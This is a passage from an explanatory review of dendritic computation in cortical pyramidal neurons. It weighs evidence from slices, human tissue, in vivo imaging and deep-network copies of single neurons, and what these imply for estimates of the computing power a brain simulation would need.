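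*Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, a review, treats this as support for earlier theory and contrasts it with the long-standing view that these dendrites add inputs linearly or with a general boost. The pattern also appears outside the neocortex. *NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* reports that in this region, which processes smell, inputs to the same apical dendrite boosted each other strongly, while inputs to different dendrites boosted each other much less. But distance along the dendrite mattered little there, so the 40-micrometre window may not hold for every kind of pyramidal neuron.

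### The order in which inputs arrive

A branch can also respond differently to the same inputs when they arrive in a different order. Branco, Clark and Häusser (2010), in *Dendritic Discrimination of Temporal Input Sequences in Cortical Neurons*, studied this in pyramidal neurons from rodent cortex using two-photon glutamate uncaging. They bathed the tissue in glutamate attached to a molecule that makes it inactive, then freed it at one spot at a time with a focused laser pulse. This let them activate chosen spines, the tiny bumps on a dendrite that carry most excitatory synapses, one after another along a single branch.

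Activating the spines from the tip of the branch towards the cell body always produced a larger voltage at the cell body than activating them in the reverse order. According to MBF Bioscience's *Neurolucida Helps Look at Whether Dendrites Can Tell Inputs Apart*, a summary by a company whose software traces neurons, the inward order also made the neuron more likely to fire and let more calcium into the branch. Activated alone, each spine had an effect within the normal range.

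Rall's theory explains part of this. A signal from the tip takes longer to reach the cell body, so if the tip receives input first, the pulses arrive closer together. *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* notes that a passive branch with fixed synapses always responds most to the inward sequence. NMDA receptors add to the difference. Current that enters near the thin, closed tip cannot drain easily, so it raises the local voltage a great deal, and the next spines to receive input are already depolarized. Current that enters near the trunk drains into it and helps the next spines less.

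*History-Dependent Excitability as a Single-Cell Substrate of Transient Memory for Information Discrimination* points out that these branches consistently favour inward sequences, so by themselves they can't pick out an arbitrary order. Simulations suggest that changes in synaptic strength could make a branch prefer an outward sequence. The count of operations must therefore allow for a program that keeps some record of where and when each branch was recently active, because a plain total per branch would lose the order.

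### Calcium spikes and back-propagating spikes

NMDA spikes are local, and on a remote branch most of their voltage fades before it reaches the cell body. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons can also produce calcium spikes near the top of the apical trunk, where the membrane is rich in calcium channels. If enough tuft branches are active together, these channels open and produce a voltage pulse that can last tens of milliseconds. The pulse is large enough to travel down the trunk and make the cell body fire, often in a rapid burst.

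A neuron's output spike starts near the cell body, where the axon begins, and travels back into the dendrites as well as along the axon. In rat layer 5 cells, Matthew Larkum, Julius Zhu and Bert Sakmann showed in 1999 that this back-propagating spike and an input to the tuft, at the top of the dendrites, can together set off a calcium spike even when each is too weak to do so alone. The calcium spike then produces a burst at the cell body. The neuron therefore responds to a coincidence between inputs to its lower parts, which triggered the output spike, and inputs to its top.

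A simple "and" between top and bottom inputs describes only some of what pyramidal neurons do. *Location-Dependent Excitatory Synaptic Interactions in Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites* reviews experiments in which sodium spikes that began in the tuft died out on the way down unless another input excited the trunk. In another experiment it reviews, glutamate applied at two points on a layer 5 trunk caused plateaus of more than half a second, and the response to the lower point largely masked the response to the upper one.

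Back-propagating spikes fade too, with a length constant of 290 micrometres in the human layer 2/3 neurons that Gidon and colleagues studied. Ten spikes at 50 per second let no calcium into the farthest branches. Ten spikes at 200 per second reached most of the apical dendrite but were still much weaker in the tuft. So whether spikes reach the top of the cell depends partly on how fast the cell is firing.

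### A human branch that computes "one or the other but not both"

Almost everything known about active dendrites came from rodents until surgeons began to supply researchers with human tissue. Gidon and colleagues used temporal lobe tissue that surgeons had removed from 27 people with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. They judged the tissue healthy because it lay away from the seizure focus or tumour, then cut it into slices and recorded from the cell body and apical dendrite of layer 2/3 neurons at the same time.

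When Gidon and colleagues injected current into the apical dendrites of human layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons, the dendrites often produced their own spikes, typically about 44 millivolts high and 4 milliseconds wide. The spikes persisted in four cells treated with a drug that blocks sodium channels, and disappeared in five treated with cadmium, which blocks calcium channels. Most dendrites, 27 of 39, fired repeatedly during a steady current. In rats, a steady current into the same type of dendrite triggers at most one dendritic spike, at the start, according to Gidon and colleagues, who cite *Dendritic Spikes in Apical Dendrites of Neocortical Layer 2/3 Pyramidal Neurons* (Larkum, Waters and colleagues, 2007).

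An ordinary spike at the cell body has the same height however strong the current that causes it. Unexpectedly, these dendritic spikes were tallest when the current only just reached threshold, and they shrank quickly as it rose further. In 12 dendrites the fall was roughly exponential, with a constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. By that fit, a current of twice the threshold produces a spike 8 per cent as tall as one at threshold. In 12 cells the dendrite fired repeatedly and drove the cell body, and in four of these, more current into the dendrite made the cell body fire less.

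A dendritic branch whose response rises and then falls as its input increases can compute exclusive or (XOR), which a point neuron cannot. A neuron computing XOR fires when exactly one of its two inputs, X and Y, is active. Suppose a point neuron gives X the weight a and Y the weight b, and fires when the total exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay silent with no input, so θ can't be negative. It must fire for X alone and for Y alone, so a and b must each be greater than θ. Then a + b is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. The neuron therefore also fires when both inputs are active, whatever the weights. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* notes that the earliest artificial networks could not compute XOR without another layer of units between input and output.

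Now suppose that X and Y reach the human dendrite, and each alone drives it to 1.1 times its threshold. The exponential fit gives:

| Active inputs | Drive, relative to threshold | Height of dendritic spike, relative to maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No spike |
| X only | 1.1 | 77% |
| Y only | 1.1 | 77% |
| Both | 2.2 | 5% |

If the cell body fires only when the dendritic spike is tall, the neuron computes XOR. The result depends on the strength of the inputs. If each input drove the branch to 0.6 times its threshold, neither would produce a spike alone, but together they would reach 1.2 times the threshold and produce a spike 60 per cent as tall as the maximum. The branch would then be computing AND.

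Gidon and colleagues showed the XOR computation in a simulation. Their compartmental model had two groups of 25 excitatory synapses and a section of apical dendrite programmed to produce spikes that shrink as input gets stronger. Either group alone caused a large dendritic spike, and both together caused a small one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the large spike because inhibition lowered the total drive towards the threshold. The slice experiments support the model's response curve, but nobody had yet activated two groups of real synapses on such a branch and seen XOR. A later simulation, *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, gives the dendrite calcium channels of this kind and again finds that the response rises and then falls as more synapses become active. Without the channels, the response only rises and levels off.

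The dendritic spikes also had less effect on the cell's output than their XOR behavior suggests. In 20 of the 37 classified cells, they did not make the cell body fire at all. In the other 17, each dendritic spike triggered one output spike, sometimes after a delay of 20 to 120 milliseconds. XOR also takes little computation. A network of point neurons can compute it with only two units in its extra layer, and a program can reproduce the dendrite's curve with a subtraction, an exponential and a comparison. The XOR result therefore shows that the cell is not a point neuron, but it is a poor measure of how much computing the cell does.

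It is still unclear how much human neurons differ from those of other species. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, treat the recordings as a sign that the physics of dendritic computation may vary between species. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022), in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*, found that human layer 2/3 neurons produce NMDA spikes less readily than rodent ones. They attributed this to the human neurons' thicker dendrites, which need more current to raise their voltage.

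### The two-layer model

Polsky, Mel and Schiller designed their experiment to test a theory that Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Mel had published in 2003. Poirazi and her colleagues had simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with a detailed compartmental model, and had looked for a simple formula that predicted its firing rate. The formula they proposed has the form

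output = g( α₁ s(n₁) + α₂ s(n₂) + … + αₖ s(nₖ) )

Here n₁ to nₖ are the weighted sums of the inputs to the k branches, one for each branch. Each thin branch applies the S-shaped function s to its sum, α is how strongly a branch affects the cell body, and g turns the final sum into a firing rate. An artificial network with one hidden layer, meaning a layer of units between its input and its output, has the same form. The branches are the hidden units and the cell body is the output unit.

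The extra layer lets a neuron detect which inputs arrive together, which a point neuron can't do. Suppose inputs A and B end near each other on one branch, and C and D on another. A and B together set off an NMDA spike, as do C and D, but A and C do not, because they lie on different branches. If one NMDA spike is enough to make the cell fire, it fires for A with B and for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. A point neuron with weights a, b, c and d and threshold θ can't do this. Firing for the first two pairs requires a + b and c + d each to exceed θ, so the four weights sum to more than 2θ. Not firing for the last two requires a + c and b + d each to be at most θ, so the same four weights sum to at most 2θ, which is a contradiction.

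The model does not explain the human XOR result. The functions s and g never fall as their inputs grow, so if all inputs are excitatory, adding one can never reduce the output. A cell of this type therefore can't respond to X or Y alone and also stay silent when both arrive. To compute XOR, it needs either inhibition or a branch whose response falls again when its input grows too strong, like the one Gidon and colleagues found. They sketch their own version of the model, in which the human neuron's basal and tuft branches compute "and", the apical dendrite computes XOR, and the cell body computes "and" or "or".

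Later work has extended the two-layer model and shown some of its limits. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* applies it to fast-spiking basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. Some of the simulated dendrites boosted clustered inputs and others damped them, so the researchers used two parallel hidden layers, one for each kind of dendrite. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* simulates a pyramidal cell with ten synapses on each of two branches and random input spikes at up to 40 per second. A two-layer model predicted the cell's firing rate, but a point neuron did not. When one branch was in the tuft and the other near the cell body, however, the curve for each branch had an unusual shape, which fits the evidence that calcium spikes link these regions in ways a simple sum does not capture.

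The final addition isn't always a plain sum either. *The kinetics of multibranch integration on the dendritic arbor* reports that in slices of rat hippocampus, inputs spread over several branches at once produced a response smaller than the sum of their separate responses. A potassium channel that opens when the voltage rises was partly responsible, since a drug that blocks it removed the effect. Bursts of input at 50 per second also removed much of the effect. Polsky and his colleagues had tested only two branches at a time.

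These complications change the number of hidden units more than the order of magnitude of the computation. Poirazi and her colleagues assigned one unit to each of several dozen thin branches. The 2004 experiments suggest instead a sliding window a few tens of micrometres long, so a branch a few hundred micrometres long could hold several units. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a modelled human cell can support about 25 NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

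If a program recalculates a branch's response each time a spike arrives there, using about ten operations, each arriving spike takes about eleven operations instead of one. The basic neuron-count estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s then rises to roughly 10^14 to 10^16. A less efficient program might recalculate 50 branches in every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not any spikes arrived. At ten operations per recalculation, that is 500,000 per neuron per second, or about 4 × 10^16 for 86 billion neurons. Both totals are below 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, and roughly 25,000 times or more below Dettmers's 10^21. If each recalculation took thirty operations, the less efficient program would slightly exceed Carlsmith's upper figure, but Dettmers's would still be about 8,000 times larger. However, a two-layer formula only approximates a cell's firing rate, and reproducing the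 timing of each spike is harder. Researchers have tested how much harder by training deep networks to imitate a detailed neuron model.

### Whether branches work independently in living animals

In a brain slice, most of a neuron's inputs are silent, and the experimenter supplies a few strong ones where they will interact. In a living brain, thousands of synapses are active all over the tree and the cell is often firing, which could change how inputs combine. Oviedo and Reyes (2012), in *Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis*, injected currents that imitated streams of synaptic input into layer 5 cells from rat cortex. While the cell stayed below its firing threshold, small inputs added linearly and larger ones produced more than their sum. Once it was firing repeatedly, the way inputs combined depended on where they arrived. The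 2004 results on thin branches all concern cells below threshold, as Polsky and his colleagues noted.

The mechanisms also need inputs that are active together to end near one another. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* cites considerable evidence for such clusters in the visual cortex, the motor cortex and the hippocampus. It also examines whether they require special wiring or whether random connections would produce enough of them by chance. The clusters give branches the inputs these mechanisms need, but they don't show that NMDA spikes shape the neuron's output from moment to moment.

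In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) studied a detailed model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell that other researchers had checked against recordings from living animals. They gave it input resembling what a cell receives in an awake brain, then tried to predict the voltage at its cell body with simpler models made of linear and nonlinear stages. A model that added up all the inputs and passed the total through a single nonlinear curve predicted the voltage with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Adding layers of local curves improved the prediction only slightly, as did letting inputs pass through parallel channels with different time courses. If real cells behave like this, a neuron under normal conditions is much closer to a point neuron than the slice experiments suggest, and simulating it takes hardly more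 computation than simulating a point neuron.

Their test has two weaknesses. The simulated cell could only be as nonlinear as its designers made it, and the test scored models on how well they matched the voltage at the cell body, averaged over all moments. Because neurons fire rarely, a model can score well and still be wrong at the few moments when a cluster of inputs determines whether the cell fires.

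Recordings from living animals raise the same doubt more directly. In 2019 two groups used calcium imaging to watch the cell bodies and apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. Both found that the dendrites and the cell body were active together most of the time, and that activity in the tuft usually spread through all of it. Valerio Francioni and Mark Harnett reviewed this work in 2022 and found surprisingly little evidence in living animals for the strongly separate compartments seen in slices. They thought a dendritic tree that acts as one unit with the cell body could still help a neuron combine different kinds of information or decide which synapses to change. Such a tree would be a poor match for a hidden layer of dozens of independent units.

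Voltage imaging, which uses light-emitting molecules to record electrical changes directly, has so far given similar results for layer 2/3 neurons. J. David Wong-Campos, Adam Cohen and colleagues reported in a 2023 preprint that in anaesthetised and awake mice much of the dendritic tree shared the same voltage, with few signs that inputs to different branches were electrically separate. How far a back-propagating spike travelled into the distant branches depended on how quickly the cell's firing had sped up.

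Defenders of dendritic computation argue that calcium imaging can make branches look less independent than they are. Calcium signals are slow, and a back-propagating spike or a calcium spike raises calcium across large parts of the dendritic tree, which can hide a small local event that triggered it moments earlier. Two branches will also look synchronised whenever the cell fires, even if they processed their inputs separately beforehand. These objections apply less to voltage imaging, which can detect smaller and faster changes but has recorded far fewer cells.

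Direct evidence from living animals also shows that dendritic spikes occur and affect how neurons respond. Gidon and colleagues cite recordings from rodents in which dendrites fired at more than 200 spikes per second without matching spikes at the cell body. One of these studies, by Spencer Smith, Michael Häusser and colleagues in 2013, found that dendritic spikes made neurons in the visual cortex more selective about what they responded to. This shows that local events influence output, but not how many branches act separately at any one time, a number that a two-layer model requires.

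Larkum made a broader case in a 2022 essay, arguing that dendrites are conceptually useful and that treating neurons as points stops researchers from forming the right ideas about how circuits work. This argument is about understanding the brain, and it could be right even if a single curve per neuron predicted most of a cell's output. He was cautious about the human neurons, saying in a 2020 news item from ECN Berlin that almost nothing was known about the same dendrites in other species and that it was still unclear how they operate when the whole brain is active. Surgeons can supply slices of human cortex, but recording from thin dendrites in a thinking person is far harder, so for now the best evidence on independent branches in an active brain comes from mice and rats.

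## Replacing one simulated neuron with a deep network

A program that replaces a pyramidal neuron may have to get the timing of each spike right, because other neurons receive the spikes individually. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to find how large a neural network must be to predict every spike of a detailed neuron model to the millisecond. They posted a preprint in 2019, revised it in 2020 and published the work in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. The claim that one brain cell is equivalent to about a thousand artificial neurons comes from this work.

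### The simulated cell and the task

The simulated neuron they copied was a compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from the rat's somatosensory cortex, the region that processes touch. Etay Hay and colleagues published the model in 2011. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) describe it in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* as having 639 compartments, with 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment, and as able to produce calcium spikes near the top of the apical trunk. They placed one excitatory synapse, with both AMPA and NMDA receptors, and one inhibitory synapse on each section of dendrite.

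They then fed the cell random input spikes in simulations of six seconds each. The input rates varied, sometimes within 10 milliseconds and sometimes over a full second, so that the training data would cover many kinds of activity. At the highest rates, the cell received 800 excitatory and 800 inhibitory spikes every 100 milliseconds, equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each delivering one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each delivering four. The cell fired about once a second on average. The training data covered more than 200 hours of simulated time, which at that rate contains over 700,000 output spikes.

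The artificial networks received the same input spikes, encoded as a grid of ones and zeros with a row for each synapse and a column for each millisecond. For every millisecond, a network had to output the probability that the cell was firing and the voltage at the cell body, using only the input from a limited stretch of the recent past. Beniaguev and colleagues tried two types of network. In the fully connected type, the first layer takes in the whole stretch at once, and each later layer combines the results for a single moment. In a temporal convolutional network, the later layers also combine results from several milliseconds of the layer before them, so the network can build long patterns out of short ones.

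### How the score works

The network outputs the probability of a spike in each millisecond, and turning that into a prediction requires a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real spikes but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of real spikes caught against the share of empty milliseconds wrongly flagged. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the trade-off in one number, the chance that the network gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

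Plain accuracy would be useless for this task because only one millisecond in a thousand contained a spike, so a network that never predicted one would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The two networks that Beniaguev and colleagues presented as good fits to the layer 5 cell scored 0.9911 and 0.9913 for area under the ROC curve, so 0.991 is in effect the threshold for a good fit. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, a network with that score ranks the wrong one as more likely to contain the spike about nine times in a thousand.

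The network can still make a fair number of mistakes when its output is converted into a spike train. Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold at which the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds that had none. This comes to about two false alarms per second, for a cell that fires once per second. Some of these are near misses, since a prediction that is one millisecond late counts as both a missed spike and a false alarm, so they also plotted how closely the predicted and real spikes lined up in time.

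### How large a network each cell needed

Beniaguev and colleagues first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose running total of input decays over time. It had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. After training on 5,000 seconds of data, a network with one hidden unit predicted the neuron's spikes very well, using the previous 80 milliseconds of input. The network learned positive weights for excitatory synapses and negative weights for inhibitory ones, although nothing in the input marked which was which. The weights shrank exponentially for older spikes, and the researchers could tell from the rate how quickly the cell's voltage decays.

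The layer 5 cell was much harder to copy. Beniaguev and colleagues tried many fully connected networks, and none fitted. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units did fit, using the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage at the cell body, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Their first preprint reported seven layers, and the journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight.

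| Simulated cell | Artificial network | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 unit | 0.9971 | 0.29% |
| Layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.9911 | 0.89% |
| Layer 5 cell | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9769 | 2.31% |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9913 | 0.87% |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 4 layers of 64 units | 0.9959 | 0.41% |

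To find the source of the difficulty, they removed only the cell's NMDA receptors, which make neighbouring inputs reinforce each other, and raised the input rates so that the cell still fired about once a second. One layer of 128 units was then enough to reproduce the cell's output. The same kind of network made more than twice as many ranking errors with the receptors present. A single hidden unit still failed on the cell without them, so the cell's shape and other channels also add some difficulty, though much less.

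When the simulated neuron lacked the receptors, the trained network gave almost no weight to synapses on the tuft, even though the neuron still produced occasional calcium spikes there. When the neuron had them, some first-layer units responded almost entirely to tuft input and summed it over a longer time than input from synapses near the cell body. Others responded to inputs that arrived in a particular order along the dendrites. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* describes this as matching the input against a set of templates, each a pattern in space and time.

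Beniaguev and colleagues also tested a single branch. They used the layer 2/3 cell model from Branco, Clark and Häusser's 2010 study of input sequences, with nine excitatory synapses spread along one branch. One layer of four units was enough to predict the voltage at the cell body. One unit summed recent input near the cell body, another summed recent input far from it, and a third responded most to spikes arriving in order from the tip inwards. The fourth responded to prolonged input far out on the branch combined with precisely timed input near the cell body.

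If every thin branch needed four units, a cell with fifty branches would need about 200, far fewer than the 896 in the seven-layer network. Some of the extra units may represent interactions between branches, or the calcium spikes and other channel effects in the layer 5 model. Others may remain only because training didn't find a smaller solution.

### Unfamiliar inputs and running speed

A network with so many weights might fit random input without having captured how the cell works. One test of this used sequences in which Branco and his colleagues had activated the branch's nine synapses one after another, five milliseconds apart, in different orders. Random input would almost never produce such a pattern. The four-unit network, trained only on random input, predicted the peak voltage for these sequences with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the index that Branco's group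 had designed for the purpose. According to the journal version, the deep network for the whole layer 5 cell also did well on inputs far outside its training data.

The networks run much faster than the model they copy. Beniaguev and colleagues' preprint, *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, reports a speedup of several orders of magnitude, and a summary with the same title on the forum of Numenta, a company that develops brain-inspired AI, puts it at about 2,000 times. The networks are faster because they skip the equations that the model solves for every compartment at every time-step. The speedup compares running times, and artificial networks suit graphics processors particularly well, so the saving in arithmetic may be smaller. Still, this result should lower the estimate of the computing power needed for anyone who thinks a brain simulation must reproduce the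 effects of electrical activity inside the dendrites, and raise it only for people who started from point neurons.

### "One neuron equals a thousand artificial neurons"

The popular figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron comes from multiplying layers by units per layer. Seven layers of 128 units make 896, and eight make 1,024. Nautilus gave the seven layers and their width, and Quanta Magazine rounded the total to about 1,000. The researchers' institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences (ELSC), gave 600 to 900 in *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, which matches five to seven layers. ELSC added that future work would have to find out which of a neuron's capabilities the brain uses. Quanta also mistook the AUC for the share of correct predictions when it wrote that the networks had reached 99 per cent accuracy.

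In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, St Jules (2021) wrote that if the figure holds, people may have underestimated the computing power of animal brains by up to a thousand times compared with artificial networks. He gave two caveats, and several more came up in the comments. By the end of that discussion, he thought a factor of ten was a reasonable guess.

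The number of units is a poor measure of computation. The single unit that copied the integrate-and-fire neuron had 8,000 weights, one for each of 100 synapses at each of 80 milliseconds. The neuron itself has 100 synaptic weights and a rate of decay. Most of the network's weights exist because it has to learn a spike's effect separately at each age of the spike. The one-layer network that failed on the full layer 5 cell had only 128 units but about seven million weights, because each unit took input from roughly 1,280 synapses over 43 milliseconds. As the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the discussion, neuron-count estimates add up operations at synapses, so replacing each neuron with a thousand units doesn't simply multiply the estimate by a thousand.

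The size of the network also depends on the score that Beniaguev and colleagues required it to reach. If they had required only 0.975, one layer of 128 units would have been enough for the full cell. At 0.995, the seven-layer network would have failed, and so would the one-layer network for the cell without NMDA receptors, which would then have looked several layers deep as well. A natural standard would be how closely a real neuron's responses agree when it receives the same spikes twice. Real synapses often fail to release their neurotransmitter, so the two responses would presumably differ, and a network that matches the neuron more closely than those responses match each other reproduces detail that other neurons can't rely on.

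Even at a fixed level of accuracy, a much smaller network might do as well, and training might have failed to find it. Beniaguev and colleagues therefore call the size of their network an upper bound. They tried only two types of network, and they released their data so that others could look for better ones.

It is also an upper bound for a simulated neuron rather than a recorded one. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, called the network an approximation of an approximation. In the model, all excitatory synapses have the same fixed strength, and the random input is spread evenly over the whole dendritic tree. Living neurons adjust their synapses and may also store information in other ways, such as the changes in gene activity that Byrnes mentioned. These differences could make a real neuron harder to copy, but realistic input could make it easier. With the lifelike input that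 Ujfalussy and colleagues used, a single curve predicted a cell's voltage about as well as the deep network did, although the cells and measures were different and the deep network also had to predict spikes.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody had run the comparison in reverse, to see how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial one. He also argued that when two systems work in different ways, each can be an inefficient copy of the other. Suppose biological neurons had to transmit the graded number that an artificial unit produces, and did so through their firing rate, with spikes at random moments. Reading the number to within 10 per cent would take about 100 spikes, because the relative error of a random count is one divided by the square root of the count. If each neuron fires once a second, it takes a thousand of them to produce 100 spikes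 in a tenth of a second. By the reasoning of the popular claim, one artificial neuron would then equal a thousand biological ones. Real neurons may use better codes, but the example shows that needing many units of one system to imitate one unit of the other doesn't establish which system is more powerful.

Irving's second objection was that the factor may not stay constant when one network copies many neurons together. Copying each cell separately means computing detail that may cancel out or go unused in the group. He noted that it is easy to construct cases in which the factor falls to one as the number of neurons grows. Beniaguev and colleagues copied one cell at a time, so their result doesn't show whether the factor shrinks for larger groups.

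Kokotajlo compared the neuron with a falling leaf. Predicting exactly where a leaf lands takes a lot of calculation, but for most purposes it's enough to know that it lands somewhere below the branch. Byrnes, like Kurzweil before him, used the example of a transistor, noting that describing one takes three equations and 22 adjustable numbers. St Jules answered that a neuron, unlike a leaf, can compute many different things, depending on the strengths of its synapses. He and Kokotajlo eventually agreed that the result is weak evidence. If one artificial unit had been enough, that would have capped the computing power a neuron could contribute. The difficulty of copying a cell is much less informative, because nearly everything in biology is difficult to copy.

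The last problem concerns learning. Training can adjust every weight in an artificial network, but Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that experience changes only a neuron's synapses, which correspond to the input layer of the copy. The weights of the deeper layers describe the physics of that type of cell and stay fixed. If so, a layer 5 neuron can adjust about ten thousand weights, while a thousand ordinary artificial neurons with as many inputs could adjust millions. The fixed weights still require arithmetic each time the network runs, unless someone finds a shorter formula for them. But they wouldn't add to what a brain can learn, and all neurons of one type could share a single copy of them in a computer's memory. Beniaguev and colleagues concluded instead that AI researchers might try building networks out of units that are themselves deep networks.

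### Human and rat neurons compared

Segev and London's laboratories later adapted the method to compare cells. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a December 2024 preprint that PNAS published in 2026 under a new title, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained the same artificial network, a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 units, on each of 24 simulated pyramidal cells. Twelve cells were from rats and 12 from humans, with three cells of each species from each of cortical layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. The worse the network predicts a cell's spikes, the more complex they take the cell to be.

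They express this as a functional complexity index (FCI):

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator, log₁₀(100), is 2. The index is 0 for a cell whose network reaches an AUC of 0.999, 0.5 at an AUC of 0.99, and 1 at an AUC of 0.9. Aizenbud and colleagues tuned the input to each cell until the cell fired about once per second, so that differences in firing rate would not distort the comparison.

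The human cells averaged 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so this doesn't mean human neurons are 70 per cent more complex. Converted back, the averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network ranked roughly 5.8 pairs in a thousand wrongly for human cells and 2.8 for rat cells. The two groups didn't overlap. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the researchers' release of their trained networks on Hugging Face, lists 0.3146 for the lowest human cell and 0.2510 for the highest rat cell. Each figure is the best of three training runs, which can differ noticeably. One rat layer 5 cell came out at 0.2510, 0.2697 and 0.3148, and the highest of these would have placed it level with the lowest human cell.

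The shape of the human cells and their synapses both contributed to their higher scores. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Among 58 measurements of shape, the total surface area of the dendrites predicted the index best and accounted for 74 per cent of its variation. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 per cent. The number of such branches alone accounted for only 29 per cent. A straight-line formula with 23 measurements and a constant has 24 adjustable numbers and can fit almost any 24 values exactly, so their report that 23 of the measurements explain the index completely means nothing.

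Aizenbud and colleagues tested two features of human synapses, stronger currents and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. Either feature alone raised the index only slightly above that of rat synapses, but both together raised it a good deal. In a simulated human layer 2/3 cell with human synapses, about 35 synapses on one branch had to be active together before their combined effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects. With rat synapses, this did not happen even with 50 active. The human values come from one group of earlier measurements, and Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from Testa-Silva and colleagues, who recorded human neurons producing NMDA spikes less readily than rodent ones.

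The index may also understate the complexity of the human cells, because the dendrites in all 24 models are passive apart from their synapses and so lack the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human cells. The finding that the most complex cells are in layer 2/3 in humans and layer 5 in rats comes from only three cells per layer. The index values depend on which artificial network copies the neuron, although the researchers found nearly the same ranking with two-layer and seven-layer networks. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a related test on layer 2/3 cells, in which deeper networks copied both species' cells better but always did worse on the human cell.

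Three-layer networks met the 0.991 threshold for every cell in the newer comparison, including the human cells, the worst of which scored 0.9928. One of the rat layer 5 cells came from the same work by Hay and colleagues as the original target, and its network scored 0.9971. The original model had voltage-driven channels throughout its dendrites, and its synapses and input also differed, so the comparison can't show which change made the task easier. But it does show that the earlier figure of five to eight layers applies to one model under one kind of input, and isn't a general property of pyramidal neurons.

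A higher index doesn't translate into a number of operations either, because the same network, with the same amount of arithmetic, copied every cell. If the rat result were a sound basis for estimating how much computation it takes to match a neuron, human neurons would presumably take more, by a factor that nobody has measured. Hebrew University's press release for the published version, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), connects the finding to human thought and suggests that it may inspire AI systems built from deeper units. But Aizenbud and colleagues compared simulated cells under random input and didn't measure any animal's abilities. A human brain also has about 400 times as many neurons as a rat's, which would make it far more capable even if the cells were identical.

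## Smaller models of one neuron and what they imply for the whole brain

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their 2021 network an upper bound because a better-designed network might do the same job with fewer parameters. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) did it with about a thousandth as many in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They suspected that the 2021 network was so large because its design suited the task badly. A convolutional network keeps no memory from one millisecond to the next, but a neuron's voltage and chemistry retain information about its past. A network that also keeps such a memory can be much smaller.

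### How the ELM neuron works

The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron is a small recurrent network, meaning its input includes its own previous state. It repeats the same steps for every millisecond of simulated time.

The model first smooths its input. Each of the 1,278 inputs has a trace, a number that jumps when a spike arrives (up for an excitatory synapse, down for an inhibitory one) and then fades by about 18 per cent per millisecond. Spikes a few milliseconds apart can therefore act together.

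The traces then enter a network with one hidden layer of 40 units, along with 20 memory values left over from the previous millisecond. This network proposes a change, Δm, to each memory value m, and the update is

m(t) = κ m(t − 1) + λ(1 − κ) Δm(t), where κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time-step, one millisecond, and τ sets how long that memory value lasts. With τ at 25 milliseconds, κ is 0.96, so the value loses 4 per cent each millisecond and keeps 37 per cent after 25 milliseconds. The factor λ, set to 10, lets new information enter faster than old information fades. A weighted sum of the memory values gives the voltage at the cell body, and a second weighted sum gives the probability of a spike.

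The memory values together represent the state a neuron carries from one moment to the next, such as the voltages in its branches or its calcium concentration, but no single value corresponds to any one of these quantities. Because the memory values feed back into the hidden layer, the same input can have different effects at different moments, much as an NMDA receptor passes more current when the membrane is already excited. Training sets the weights and can also adjust each τ.

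### How small the copy can be

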